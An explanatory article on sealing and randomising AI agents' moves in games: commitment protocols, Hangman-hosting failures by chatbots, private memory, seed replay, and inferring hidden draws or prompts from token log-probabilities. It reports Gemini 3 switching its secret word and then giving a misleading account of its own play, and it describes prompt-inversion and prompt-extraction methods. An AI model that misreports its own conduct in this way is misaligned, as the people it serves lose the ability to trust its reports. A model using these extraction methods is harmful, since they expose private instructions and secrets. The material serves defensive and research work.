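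Sealed messages of this general kind go back to a puzzle about playing cards over the telephone. Shamir, Rivest and Adleman (1979), in *Mental Poker*, first prove that two players cannot deal themselves a fair hand by exchanging messages, and then give a method for doing it. Their proof uses a deck of three cards, with one card for each player:

- Take the messages from one deal and list the cards that Alice could hold, given exactly those messages.
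- If the list has one card, Bob can in principle work out what she holds.
- If it has all three, then whatever card Bob holds, Alice might hold it too.
- So the list has exactly two cards, and by the same reasoning so does the list for Bob.
- Two lists of two cards from a deck of three must overlap, so both players could end up with the same card.

The method that works despite the proof uses encryption that two players can apply and remove in any order, like two padlocks on one box. Bob locks all 52 cards, shuffles them and sends them to Alice. She sends back five for his hand and five for hers, adding her own lock to hers. Bob removes his lock from all ten and returns her five, still under her lock. At the end both reveal their keys, so each can check the other's play. It is computationally infeasible to find two keys that open one box to different cards, so a player can't later claim that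 a box held a different card. The method doesn't contradict the proof, because the messages do determine the hands, which stay private only because breaking the encryption takes too much computation.

That work protected less than it seemed to. In the example encryption that Shamir and colleagues give, each card is a number, and a player locks it by raising it to a secret power and keeping the remainder after division by a large number, which can be a prime. The power must be odd, and in this arithmetic of remainders an odd power turns squares into squares and non-squares into non-squares. Anyone can quickly test whether a number is a square, so Alice can tell whether each locked card started as a square or a non-square. This leaks one yes-or-no fact about each card.

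Goldwasser and Micali (1982) set a stricter standard for encryption, under which an adversary who knows the method and has the encrypted message should be unable to learn anything about the original. A seal on a two-way draw needs this standard because leaking one bit of information about the draw reveals it completely. Coppersmith, in *Cheating at Mental Poker*, found two further ways to cheat if players implement the card scheme carelessly. One works if the scheme's prime minus 1 has a small prime factor. The other works if the cheater can choose the random-looking bits that pad the names of the cards. Anyone building a sealing protocol is safer with a standard hash function from a well-tested library than with a scheme of their own.

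A real seal also differs from the ideal envelope of game theory because a player with unlimited computing power could open it, and an exact equilibrium has to account for such a player. *Pseudo-Equilibria* (2025) therefore defines a weaker kind of equilibrium. It proves that an equilibrium of the game with ideal envelopes becomes an equilibrium of this weaker kind when players replace the envelopes with a computationally secure protocol.

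### Could a chatbot seal its own secret?

*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a conversation from November 2025 in which Gemini 3 hosts the game. A summary of the model's reasoning shows that it chose GALAXY. On the next turn, the user asked whether the word had an A, and the model reasoned as if the word were JUNGLE and answered no. When the user asked whether the word was written down anywhere, Gemini said that it was not. It then offered to restart the game and begin by printing a hash of the word, so that it could not change the word later.

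The offer is sound except that it leaves out the salt. Without a salt, the user could hash every six-letter word in a dictionary in well under a second. The user might not need the whole dictionary, because Baldelli and colleagues found that the models in their experiments kept choosing the same few words. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, for example, chose "planet" most often. The hash also would not have helped Gemini remember its word, which takes private memory.

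A chatbot without a code tool also probably could not have computed the hash. Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, had gpt-oss-120b work through MD5, an older hash function. Small tools did the arithmetic, and the model had to call them in the right order and carry four intermediate numbers from each call to the next. One short input takes 196 calls, with later calls depending on earlier results. A model that got each call right 99% of the time would finish correctly only about 14% of the time.

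On one provider's servers, 34 runs produced a hash, and 21 of the hashes were correct. Another 71 runs there produced none, although some were development runs that the researchers had aborted. On a second provider, only two runs produced a hash, and both were wrong. Success fell sharply when the model's own earlier reasoning was missing from its context, and moving the same words into the visible reply did not help.

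In a harder version, Pai and Xian replaced the arithmetic tools with further copies of the model, each answering three times and taking the majority result. The arithmetic was then mostly right, and most failures happened because the main model miscopied a number or skipped steps. So a model can compute a hash from scratch, but this one needed nearly two hundred separate calls and often failed. A chatbot that types a hash straight into its reply has none of this support. Stronger models may do better, but the user can't tell a correct hash from 32 invented characters until the end of the game, when a wrong hash makes an honest host look like a cheat. MD5 is also a poor choice because researchers have long known how to construct two texts with the same MD5 hash, so the hash doesn't reliably bind the host to one choice.

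A code tool can compute a hash in microseconds, but the model has to call it. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked models to reason about whether they needed a tool before acting. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2%, because it described the tool calls it meant to make and never produced a valid one. Software around the model should therefore do the salting and hashing as a fixed step.

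### One seal is enough

A simultaneous game can be fair when only one player seals their move. In *Coin Flipping by Telephone*, Blum (1981) imagines Alice and Bob, newly divorced and living in different cities, who want to toss a coin for the car. Bob doesn't want to call heads and then hear Alice say that she has flipped the coin and he has lost. So Alice picks a whole number x and sends Bob f(x), where f is easy to compute and hard to reverse. Bob tells Alice whether he thinks x is even or odd. Alice then sends x, and Bob checks it against f(x).

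In this version of matching pennies, Alice seals her coin and Bob plays his openly. He can toss his coin after Alice's message arrives and announce the result, so he needs no salt, hash or place to keep a secret.

An agent can take Bob's place by asking the counterparty to seal its choice first. The agent then draws after the counterparty has committed, so there is no exposure window, and an eavesdropper or a dishonest platform employee has nothing useful to pass on. This works only if the seal is binding, because a counterparty that could open its seal either way would wait for the agent's move and then pick the winning side.

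Blum noticed that a function can be hard to reverse and still give away whether x is even. (Take any such function and attach the last digit of x to its result.) His solution was a function under which Alice's message fits both answers equally well:

1. Bob multiplies two secret primes, each of which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, and gives Alice only the product n.
2. Alice picks x and sends the remainder of x² after division by n.
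3. Four numbers have this same square. A quickly computed property called the Jacobi symbol is +1 for two of them and −1 for the other two.
4. Bob guesses the symbol of Alice's x, and she then reveals x.

In a small example with n = 3 × 7 = 21, Alice might pick 2 and send 4. The numbers 2, 5, 16 and 19 all have a square that leaves a remainder of 4. The symbol is −1 for 2 and 19, and +1 for 5 and 16, so Bob can't work out which kind she picked, however much he computes. To cheat, Alice would have to reveal 5 or 16 instead. But the difference between 5 and 2 is 3, which is one of Bob's primes, so finding a number to cheat with amounts to factoring n. Blum used primes of 80 digits and assumed that they would stay secret for no more than five years.

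Blum's seal hides the move perfectly, but it binds the player only as long as factoring is hard. No seal can do both perfectly. If a sealed message fits two actions, a player with unlimited computing power can find the second way to open it. If it fits only one, the other side, with the same power, can find out which. Perfect hiding helps an agent that has to seal, because advances in code-breaking can't expose its move.

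Blum's protocol can also prove that a choice was random, whereas a seal on a tax office's list of audits proves only that the office did not change the list. Each of Alice's random bits is decided by whether Bob's guess was right. If Bob guesses at random, she cannot control the bits, and he doesn't know them until she reveals her numbers. She can use the bits in the meantime and prove later that they came from his guesses.

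Having both players seal their moves is more familiar, but easier to get wrong. If each player sends a hash of only its action and salt, the counterparty, who wins if the coins match, can send back the agent's own hash without knowing which action it contains. When the agent reveals heads and its salt, the counterparty reveals the same action and salt and wins. Adding each player's name to the hashed text prevents this, because the counterparty would then need a hash containing its own name, which it cannot compute without the agent's salt.

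| Order of moves | What the agent exposes while the counterparty can still choose | Who can see the result and refuse to finish |
|---|---|---|
| Both submit to a trusted platform | Its submitted move, to the platform only | Nobody |
| Counterparty seals, then the agent plays openly | Nothing | The counterparty |
| Agent seals, then the counterparty plays openly | The hash, and anything its behavior gives away | The agent |
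| Both seal, then both reveal | The same, if the agent seals first | Whoever reveals second |

### How seals fail

A player who has sealed a losing move may not reveal it. If the rules cancel an unfinished round of matching pennies, the sealer wins 1 in half the rounds and gets 0 in the rest, an average profit of 0.5 a round. The other player would need a signal that is right 75% of the time to do as well. No exchange of messages between two parties can remove this advantage completely, so the remedy has to come from outside the messages. The simplest is to count a missing reveal as a loss, with a third party holding a deposit if the loser might not pay. An honest agent that crashes and loses its salt then also loses the round.

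In Blum's remedy, the players sign their messages, and if one of them stops halfway, a judge orders both to finish. He also points out that if Alice hears nothing back after sending her sealed numbers, Bob could later claim that he had sent his guesses and that she quit because she lost. To guard against this, she can ask the judge for a letter that ends the protocol.

Reusing a salt lets the counterparty work out a committed move before it is revealed. After the first reveal the counterparty knows the salt, so it can hash both possible actions with it and see which result matches the next commitment. If the hashed text doesn't include the round number, the counterparty may not have to wait for a reveal, since equal hashes mean equal moves. A salt the counterparty can predict is just as bad, so the language model should not make up its own.

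An escrow, a third party that holds both players' moves, can collude with one of them. The players can avoid trusting it with their moves by giving it only salted hashes and deposits. Blum allows for an intermediary who picks n for everyone. If this intermediary secretly gave Alice the prime factors of n, she could open her seals either way and cheat Bob. Giving them to Bob would not help him, because Alice's messages hide her choice even from someone who knows them.

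The agent's choice can also leak if the agent seals it and then keeps chatting while the counterparty is still free to choose. The hash reveals nothing, but the agent's wording or pauses may. The agent should finish talking before it draws, or get the counterparty to seal before the conversation starts. Some draws have to happen before the talking ends, such as the host's word in Hangman, and then the agent has to keep the result private.

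## Keeping a draw that has to be made early

An agent has to draw early when its later messages or actions must be consistent with the draw. A Hangman host has to choose a word before answering the first guess. An agent that decides to bluff about having another buyer has to keep up the story until the deal closes while remembering that the buyer doesn't exist. A security team has to post its guards before the attackers arrive, and an attacker who sees one guard may learn something about the others. Sealing the draw doesn't remove the problem, because the agent still has to remember what it sealed.

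Many chatbots can't remember a draw of this kind. On each turn, the software sends the model the conversation so far but usually leaves out the hidden reasoning from earlier turns, so a host that chose a word in its reasoning has lost it by the time the first guess arrives.

### Why a chat log cannot hold a secret

Baldelli and colleagues state this limit as a theorem. They call an agent public-only if each reply depends on nothing but the visible conversation and chance:

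yₜ ~ π(· | Hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

Here Hₜ₋₁ is the conversation up to the previous turn, xₜ is the user's new message, yₜ is the reply, and π is the rule that gives each possible reply its probability. In the tasks they consider, the agent picks a secret from a list at the start. From then on, the rules of the task fix the right reply to every message, given the secret and the conversation so far. The agent should meet two requirements:

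- Consistency: all its replies are the right ones for a single secret, fixed at the start.
- Secrecy: until the rules themselves pin down the secret, at least two candidates still fit the public conversation.

The theorem is that no public-only agent can guarantee both if the list has two or more entries. Two words are enough to show why:

1. The host may choose "lamp" or "lime". The chat so far shows four blanks, which fit both.
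2. The player asks whether the word contains an A. The right answer is yes for "lamp" and no for "lime".
3. A public-only host has only the chat to go on, and the chat is the same whichever word it chose. So it answers yes with the same probability r in both cases.
4. Consistency requires r = 1 if the word is "lamp" and r = 0 if it is "lime". No value of r does both.

If the two words are equally likely, the host contradicts its own word half the time whatever r is, since ½(1 − r) + ½r = ½. The argument works for any two candidates that some question can tell apart. Hangman always has such a question, because two different words of the same length differ in at least one position, and the player can guess a letter that stands there. The host could escape by putting a clue in the chat, but the player can read the clue too. (An encrypted clue would need a key, and a public-only host has nowhere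 to keep one.)

The theorem is about a secret fixed at the start, but a host may not need one. Suppose the host has a list of 100 words and 40 of them contain an A. When the player guesses A, the host says yes with probability 0.4, chooses the positions to fill in by the same method, and continues with the words that still fit. Every possible conversation is then as probable as if the host had drawn one of the 100 words at the start. A player who sees a single conversation can't tell the difference, and there is no finished draw to steal until the last guess. Gemini 3 described something similar when a user challenged it, saying it had checked each guess against any word that would fit the board.

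Drawing piece by piece has limits. The host has to get the probabilities right and then follow them, which language models do badly without help. The method also fails if the draw has effects outside the chat, such as a guard already at a post or a hash already sent, or if the counterparty can go back. Many chat products let a user edit an earlier message and rerun the conversation from that point, so a player could ask for the word in two runs and get two different words.

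### Splitting the conversation to test a host

Baldelli and colleagues tested for this by splitting conversations. A scripted player starts a game with the model as host, and after four turns the software copies the conversation into several branches. In one branch, the player asks the host to reveal its secret. In each of the others, the player asks whether the secret is a particular candidate. The five candidates include the secret revealed in the first branch, and all of them fit the answers given so far. The host passes if it says yes to its revealed secret and no to the other four.

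They used two tasks. In Hangman, the host picks an English word and the player guesses letters. In the diagnosis task, the model picks a disease and plays the patient, and a medical trainee asks yes-or-no questions about symptoms. The second task is closer to how people use chatbots to study, and a trainee could not easily notice that the patient's disease keeps changing.

The four open-weight models were gpt-oss with 20 and 120 billion parameters and Qwen3 with 32 and 235 billion. There were 50 games for each combination of model, task and memory. The table shows the percentage of games passed, with Hangman first and diagnosis second.

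| Memory | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain model) | 2 / 2 | 12 / 26 | 4 / 12 | 12 / 14 |
| Best of four existing memory systems | 6 / 4 | 14 / 50 | 6 / 20 | 8 / 28 |
| All earlier reasoning kept | 94 / 66 | 82 / 54 | 94 / 16 | 98 / 82 |
| Private notes, updated when the model chooses | 50 / 46 | 72 / 50 | 12 / 14 | 78 / 26 |
| Private notes, updated in a fixed step | 76 / 70 | 98 / 96 | 92 / 18 | 100 / 56 |

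The four existing systems (Mem0, A-Mem, LightMem and MemoryOS) save facts from the conversation and retrieve them when they seem relevant, so they can't recall a word that never appeared in it. In one Hangman game, Mem0 had stored that the player wanted six lives and wanted to guess H, B and I, but it had not stored the host's word.

Mem0 reached 50% with gpt-oss-120b on the diagnosis task, better than the theorem might suggest for an existing memory system. This is probably because gpt-oss-120b tended to name sarcoidosis when asked for a realistic but non-obvious condition. A model that picks sarcoidosis afresh in every branch passes the test without remembering anything, and a counterparty who knows this tendency can guess the secret before the game starts.

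Private memory is text that the agent keeps between turns and the counterparty can't read. In the last two rows of the table, it is a short block of notes, typically under 100 tokens, with sections for plans, facts and current observations. One host's notes contained the secret word "puzzle", the letters already guessed and the number of lives left. Keeping all earlier reasoning also works, but it takes about ten times as much text, and the amount grows with every turn.

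The notes worked better when the software prompted the model to update them. When the model had to decide for itself to save something, it often didn't, and Qwen3-32B passed only 12% of Hangman games. Qwen3-32B passed 92% when the software called the model a second time after every reply, showed it the reasoning and the reply, and asked it to update the notes.

Without their secrets, the models failed in different ways. gpt-oss-20b usually rejected every candidate, including the one it had just named in the other branch. gpt-oss-120b did the same in the diagnosis task, but in Hangman it often said yes to several words. Some hosts denied the revealed secret and confirmed another. Qwen3-32B often wrote its disease into the open chat during the diagnosis task, which defeats the purpose of private memory, and it never passed more than 20% of those games with any kind of memory. Baldelli and colleagues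 suspect that its training to be helpful and open overrides the rules of the game, though they didn't test this.

The overall pattern held when Baldelli and colleagues split Hangman games with gpt-oss-120b after two, six or eight turns. The model passed 96–98% of the time when it had private notes with a fixed update step, and the plain model passed 8–18% of the time. But with 50 games per cell, a score of 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points either way. The score also covers only the answers given after the split, so it doesn't measure whether the host marked the earlier letters correctly.

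An agent without private memory therefore either has no draw to leak or has written it where the counterparty can read it. Private memory lets an agent keep an early draw, but also gives an intruder something to look for. The private notes exist for the whole exposure window, and the software puts them back into the model's input on every turn. Anyone who can read the agent's stored state, or a log of the model's input, can learn the draw. The draw is also in the model's input while it writes to the counterparty.

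For some tasks, the model doesn't need access to the secret. In Hangman, the word and the rules determine the answer to each guess, so a small program can store the word and mark the letters while the model handles the conversation. An agent that bluffs does need access, because it has to use the secret to decide what to pretend.

### Whether the model can make the draw

Private memory preserves a draw but doesn't make it random. In the Hangman games, gpt-oss-20b chose "python" more often than any other word, Qwen3-32B leaned toward "elephant" and Qwen3-235B toward "apple". Foster measured this kind of predictability in a game where the right probabilities are known. Each cell gives Row's prize and then Column's, in units of a base prize of $10, $100 or $1,000:

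| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | k, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Bottom | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

Row wants to match (Top with Left, Bottom with Right) and Column wants to avoid a match. Row earns k, which is 2, 4 or 8, when Top meets Left. If Row plays Top half the time, Column does equally well with either choice. If Column plays Left with probability c, Row earns kc + (1 − c) from Top and c + 2(1 − c) from Bottom, which are equal when c = 1/k. So raising k should leave Row's mix at 50/50 and make Column play Left less often.

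Foster gave the game to three open-weight models (Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning) and three commercial ones (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash). With reasoning on and no source of randomness, all six responded to Row's prize when they played Row. At k = 8 they chose Top in 95% to 99.7% of replies, similar to the 96% for people in the original experiment with this game.

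Gemma 4 often gave the same answer every time it saw the same prompt. It received 72 versions of the Row prompt at k = 4 and k = 8, which differed in the letters that stood for the actions, the order of the options and the size of the prizes. It answered each version 40 times, and in 65 of the 72 versions it chose Top every time. At k = 2, where neither action has a bigger prize, it chose whichever action the prompt listed first in all 1,440 replies. Foster had listed each action first in half the prompts, so Gemma's overall share of Top at k = 2 was exactly 50%, although it never mixed.

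The models often worked out the equilibrium correctly and still settled on a single action. Foster read 68 replies in full, and all 16 from Gemma did this. In one, Gemma wrote that it ought to be tossing a coin, then continued, "But since I have to pick one". Picking one action is mathematically sound against a Column player who plays Left with probability 1/k, because Top and Bottom then earn the same. It becomes a disadvantage when Column can predict the choice. A Column player who expects Top plays Right and earns 2, instead of the equilibrium average of 1.5.

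A counterparty could predict the choice without any access to the agent by running its own copy of the model on a close guess at the prompt. Two separate requests to Gemma with the same Row prompt gave the same action 99% to 100% of the time.

Foster also tested whether the models' trouble was in choosing the probabilities or in following them. In a task with no opponent, the prompt told them to choose one letter with a stated probability and the other letter otherwise. With reasoning on, Gemma and Qwen3.8 each chose the more likely letter in all 3,840 replies where the probabilities were unequal, so a letter that should have come up a third of the time never did. Raising the temperature didn't fix this. Without reasoning, Gemma chose the more likely letter in all 23,040 replies, across every temperature that still gave usable answers.

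Showing the models their own past choices made their overall shares look better but their next choice easier to guess. When the target was 50/50 and each model could see its earlier picks in a run of ten, five of the six chose the named letter 49% to 55% of the time, but they did so by switching letters in 80% to 99% of consecutive decisions. In matching pennies against these models, a counterparty who saw the last move and bet on a switch would be right at least 80% of the time and win at least 0.6 a round. All 48 of Gemma's runs contained exactly five of each letter, whereas a fair coin gives an even split in only about a quarter of runs of ten. So an agent that keeps private notes should not use its list of past draws to choose the next one.

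### What a random number fixes

A random number tool mostly fixed the models' failure to follow stated probabilities. In the task without an opponent, all six models used it for nearly every decision. Where the probabilities were unequal, Gemma, Qwen3.8 and Nemotron chose the less likely letter 663, 667 and 667 times out of 3,840, and following the probabilities exactly would give about 666. The average gap between the stated and actual shares fell from 15–19 percentage points to 1–3, about what luck alone would produce.

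In the game itself, the tool helped only some of the models, because each model decided whether to use it. To estimate how much an opponent could still gain, Foster used half of a model's replies to find the opponent's best response and tested that response on the other half. The gains in the table are percentages of what the opponent would earn in equilibrium.

| Model | Decisions in which it drew a number (k = 4 and 8) | Opponent's gain without the tool | Opponent's gain with the tool |
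|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 99% | 25.8% | −1.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 85% | 23.6% | 3.7% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 94% | 56.2% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 62% | 21.5% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62% | 15.9% | 6.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 7% | 24.1% | 11.1% |

For Haiku and Luna, the remaining gains are too small to distinguish from zero. Foster had only ten replies per prompt version from the commercial models, though, so he could have missed a real gain. His upper limits on the gain for an opponent who knew the models' exact probabilities are 14.3% for Haiku and 18.5% for Luna.

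An agent that draws a random number also needs the right probabilities. Nemotron used the tool in 94% of decisions but aimed for the wrong ones. As Column at k = 8, it played Left 30.6% of the time instead of 12.5%. Gemma drew a number in 98% of decisions at k = 2, where it reasoned that the actions were equally good, but almost never when the prize for Top was large.

An earlier experiment, in Yang's *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (2025), gave models a finished random choice instead of a number. Five models played a horse-racing game in which each player has seven horses, with speeds from 1 to 7, and enters one per round. The faster horse wins the point, and no horse runs twice. Picking at random among the remaining horses is an equilibrium. Before each round, the software drew a random horse for each model and showed it only to that model, which could enter the horse or ignore it.

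The weaker models mostly ignored the suggestion, whatever the prompt said. The stronger ones tended to follow it once the prompt told them that random play was the equilibrium, but they returned to their own plans against weak opponents. Yang ran only ten tournaments per pair of models, and newer models have since replaced all the ones tested. The results still agree with Foster's on the main point, that a model given a private random choice may not use it.

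Foster recommends stating the probabilities and supplying the random number when the right mix is known. The model can still ignore the number. For an early draw, a program can instead pick the word or role from a list and write it into the private notes before the conversation begins.

### The record that a random number leaves

A number from a tool appears in the text the model reads, and the software may save that text. In Foster's task with stated probabilities, the models almost always used the number in the same way, choosing the named letter if the number was below the stated probability. Haiku's final letter fit this rule in 1,076 of 1,080 decisions, so anyone who saw the number and knew the prompt could have predicted its choice almost every time.

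Gemma was a partial exception. When the odds were even, it used the reverse rule in 201 of 480 decisions, so an observer who assumed the usual rule would have been right only 58% of the time. But the reversals were an accidental habit of the model, and an observer who learned when they happen could guess more accurately.

Hydari and Iqbal advise anyone who runs an agent to log the model's input, every tool call and its result, and every change to the agent's stored state. These logs are useful because the final answer alone rarely shows where a run went wrong. An agent in a game needs them too, but each one holds another copy of the draw. The operator can keep the logs and still protect the draw if nobody who might pass it on can open them before the counterparty has made its binding move.

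### Seeds and replay

Someone who has never seen the draw may still be able to compute it from the seed of the pseudorandom generator. Hydari and Iqbal demonstrate this kind of replay by loading two separate copies of GPT-2, a small older model, and giving them the same prompt, settings and seed. Both copies pick every token at random, yet they are meant to write the same 40 tokens. At each step, the same text gives the same probabilities and the same seed gives the same random number, so both copies pick the same token. Each copy adds that token to its text, so the texts still match at the next step.

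To compute a draw in the middle of a game, the counterparty needs to know both the seed and how many random numbers the agent has already used. Each token uses one random number, so if the generator keeps running, the same prompt can produce a different token the next time. Resetting the generator to its seed and repeating the same steps reproduces the old tokens.

Commercial services are harder to replay. A provider usually processes several customers' requests together, and the mix can slightly change the numerical results. Some providers let the caller set a seed but promise only that the output will usually repeat. This variation gives an agent little protection when the draw is a single token. If it shifts the boundary between heads and tails from 0.500 to 0.501, the pick changes only when the random number falls between the two, which happens once in a thousand draws.

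Longer reasoning is more likely to differ when it is rerun. If each of 1,000 tokens had a 1 in 1,000 chance of changing, the whole text would repeat only 37% of the time. But a different text may still end in the same move.

A short seed may also leak through the agent's writing. In *Steganography Without Modification*, Mächtle, Sander and colleagues (2026) recovered 32-bit seeds from text that language models had generated using those seeds.

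The safest practice is to take fresh randomness from the operating system for every draw. Operating systems collect it from unpredictable physical events, and there is no long-lived seed for the counterparty to find. A fixed seed makes laboratory experiments repeat exactly, but it is dangerous in a live agent. Yang used fixed seeds for the horse suggestions, and in a real match an opponent who knew the seed could have worked out every suggestion in advance.

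An agent's owner may still want to check afterwards that a move followed from the random draw. Foster's experiments show one way to do this. The software derived a new seed for each number from a master seed, the decision's identifier and the number's place in the sequence. It never showed the seeds to the models, and it archived every number so that an audit could replay them. Foster published the master seeds with the results, after all the games had been played.

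A live agent still has games to play, so publishing a master seed after the first round would reveal all its later draws. It should take a new seed of at least 128 bits from the operating system for each draw, use it once, and store it as carefully as the draw itself. It can disclose the seed once the counterparty has made its binding move. If the draw has to stay hidden for a whole conversation, as the host's word does in Hangman, the agent has to wait until the game is over.

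With a disclosed seed, an auditor can confirm that the seed leads to the move, but the agent could have tried several seeds and kept the one whose result it preferred. To rule this out, an owner needs a record from the program that supplied the randomness, showing that the agent asked for only one seed.

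## Token probabilities

While an agent keeps an early draw in its private notes, the draw is part of the model's input every time it writes to the counterparty. The draw slightly changes the probability of almost every word the model might write. Some services report these probabilities along with the text, so someone who sees them can infer the draw even from a reply whose text reveals almost nothing.

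After an agent makes its draw, the probabilities of everything it writes depend on the draw and can identify it. If the agent draws by sampling a token, the probabilities for that token are the same whichever move comes out, so they show the agent's policy but contain no information about the draw.

### Probabilities computed before the draw

If an agent's policy is not the best mix, its token probabilities reveal the mistake in the first reply. In matching pennies, where the best mix is 50/50, a counterparty that sees these probabilities can read a 60/40 bias directly as 0.6 and 0.4. A counterparty that sees only the moves needs a few hundred rounds to be fairly sure of the bias, because luck alone moves the share of heads by about ten percentage points either way in a hundred rounds.

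*Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) gives an example of such a report. A Google model labels a sentence about a restaurant as positive, negative or neutral. It answers "Neutral" with a log-probability of −0.0214, and the report lists −4.8219 for "Positive" and −5.6293 for "Negative". These are probabilities of about 97.9%, 0.8% and 0.4%. If the three labels were moves in a game, the counterparty could prepare for "Neutral" and would almost always be right, without seeing which move was drawn.

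An operator can also leak the draw by blanking out the agent's move in a log but leaving the log-probability of the chosen token visible. If the policy is 60% heads and 40% tails, the log-probability is −0.51 for heads and −0.92 for tails, so anyone who knows the policy can infer the move. At exactly 50/50, both moves have a log-probability of −0.69, so the value doesn't reveal which one the agent drew.

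### A reply written after the draw

Suppose the agent has drawn Left or Right with equal probability and recorded the draw in its private notes. The counterparty asks whether the agent is ready to play, and the agent replies "Ready." The model gives this reply a probability of 0.90 if the notes contain Left and 0.80 if they contain Right.

The text "Ready." alone is weak evidence that the agent chose Left. Its likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.80 = 1.125, which raises the probability of Left from 0.50 to 0.53. If the counterparty guesses Left after "Ready." and Right after any other reply, it guesses correctly 55% of the time, and the agent loses 0.1 a round on average in a game like matching pennies.

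Suppose the counterparty also sees the reply's log-probability. It runs the same model on the same conversation, once with Left in the notes and once with Right, and gets a value of ln 0.90 = −0.105 for Left and ln 0.80 = −0.223 for Right. If the number displayed with the agent's reply is −0.105, the draw was Left. The agent now loses 1 every round.

For a reply of several tokens, the observer adds up the log-probabilities. If d is a possible draw and t₁, t₂ and so on are the tokens of the reply, the total is

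ℓ(d) = Σᵢ ln P(tᵢ | conversation, d, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

An observer with a copy of the model can compute ℓ(Left) and ℓ(Right) from the text alone. Their difference is the log-likelihood ratio, here 0.118, which is all the evidence the text contains about the draw. The displayed number is more informative because the agent's model computed it with the true draw in its input. It must equal one of the two totals, so the observer can identify the draw by checking which one it matches. An unusual reply doesn't hide the draw either. If "Not yet." had a probability of 0.05 after Left and 0.10 after Right, the displayed number would be −3.00 after Left and −2.30 after Right.

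### Rounding

Rounding the log-probabilities does not always hide the agent's draw. To one decimal, the log-probabilities of "Ready." are −0.1 and −0.2, so the observer can still tell the draws apart. One decimal does hide a smaller difference in probability, such as 0.90 against 0.87, since both log-probabilities round to −0.1. Dong's sample code prints four decimals, which is enough to distinguish even 0.9000 from 0.8999.

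Rounded to whole units, both values for "Ready." become 0, so the observer has only the text to go on. A longer reply can make the difference visible again. For example, if a reply has nine tokens, each with a probability of 0.90 after Left and 0.80 after Right, the total log probabilities are −0.95 and −2.01, which round to −1 and −2. Two totals that differ by more than 1 never round to the same whole number.

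In an ordinary reply, some tokens are more probable after Left and others after Right, so the differences partly cancel in the total. They don't cancel if the service rounds each token's log-probability separately. A token with a log-probability of −0.45 after Left and −0.55 after Right rounds to 0 after Left and −1 after Right. If log-probabilities were spread evenly between whole numbers, a gap of 0.1 would cross a rounding boundary one time in ten, and a reply of 40 such tokens would have a better than 98% chance of at least one crossing. Real replies contain many tokens that are almost certain under either draw, and these round to 0 both times, so the observer would need a longer reply.

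### What the observer needs

An observer who wants to match a displayed number to a draw needs four things:

- The same model, or a good copy. For an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, this is easy. If the operator has trained the model further on its own data, the public version gives slightly different probabilities.
- The rest of the model's input. The observer has seen the conversation, but it may have to guess the operator's instructions and the wording of the private notes. Hidden reasoning is harder to guess, because it can run to hundreds of tokens.
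- A short list of possible draws. Two draws take two runs of the model, and a Hangman host with a list of 100 words takes 100. The observer can't try every possible 128-bit random string.
- Numerical noise smaller than the gap between the draws. An observer can measure the noise by sending its own request several times. If the results vary by 0.001, a gap of 0.118 is easy to see.

A poor copy or a wrong guess at the instructions acts like extra noise. If the observer's errors follow a normal curve and are independent from token to token, the chance that it names the draw correctly from the numbers is

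q = Φ(√n · g / 2σ)

where g is the gap per token, n is the number of tokens, σ is the typical size of an error, and Φ is the share of a normal curve that lies below a given point. The table uses the gap from the "Ready." example and treats that reply as one token.

| Typical error per token (σ) | q from 1 token | q from 25 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | over 0.999 | over 0.999 |
| 0.05 | 0.88 | over 0.999 |
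| 0.2 | 0.62 | 0.93 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.62 |

The figures in the last column are too favorable to the observer. A wrong guess at the instructions can shift the estimated probabilities of many tokens in related ways, and these errors don't average out as the reply gets longer.

### Evidence that probabilities reveal hidden text

In *Language Model Inversion* (2023), Morris, Zhao and colleagues tested a harder version of this problem, in which the observer has no list of candidates and must reconstruct a hidden prompt word for word. They first checked how long a small change in the input stays visible. They took 100 Wikipedia passages, replaced one word in the first sentence of each with a synonym, and compared the model's next-token probabilities at later points in the text. Far from the swap, the probabilities of likely tokens were almost the same as before, but those of unlikely tokens still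 differed. A word can therefore leave a trace in the probabilities even when it no longer affects what the model will probably write.

They then trained a second model to turn one list of next-token probabilities back into the prompt that produced it. It was trained on about two million prompts and handled prompts of up to 64 tokens. It recovered 27% of unseen prompts exactly on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 23% on the chat version. GPT-4, shown only the most likely next tokens and some worked examples, recovered none exactly. Tricking the model into repeating its prompt also recovered none exactly on the chat version, but the best trick recovered 36.5% on the plain version, more than the trained inverter.

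Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, improved on this by using the probabilities from many consecutive tokens. The obstacle had been the amount of data, since each token comes with one probability for every entry in the vocabulary. But a model computes that whole list from a much shorter list of numbers, its hidden state h, which is its internal summary of the text so far. For any token i and a fixed reference token r,

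ln pᵢ − ln pᵣ = (wᵢ − wᵣ) · h

where wᵢ and wᵣ are fixed lists of numbers that belong to the two tokens. Each log-probability therefore gives one linear equation in h, and as many independent equations as h has entries contain everything that the full list does. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, this cuts the requirement from 100,277 probabilities per token to an estimated 4,600.

Nazir and colleagues trained their inverter on the same collection of prompts that Morris and colleagues used, and tested it on Llama 2 Chat. The table shows the percentage of prompts the inverter recovered exactly. The second and third sets of prompts came from outside the training collection.

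| Tokens of output observed | General instructions | Coding requests | Conversations with an assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.3 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| 16 | 40.5 | 23.4 | 6.6 |
| 32 | 47.0 | 59.6 | 11.9 |
| 64 | 51.1 | 60.5 | 13.0 |
| Best earlier method | 23.4 | 16.9 | 6.6 |

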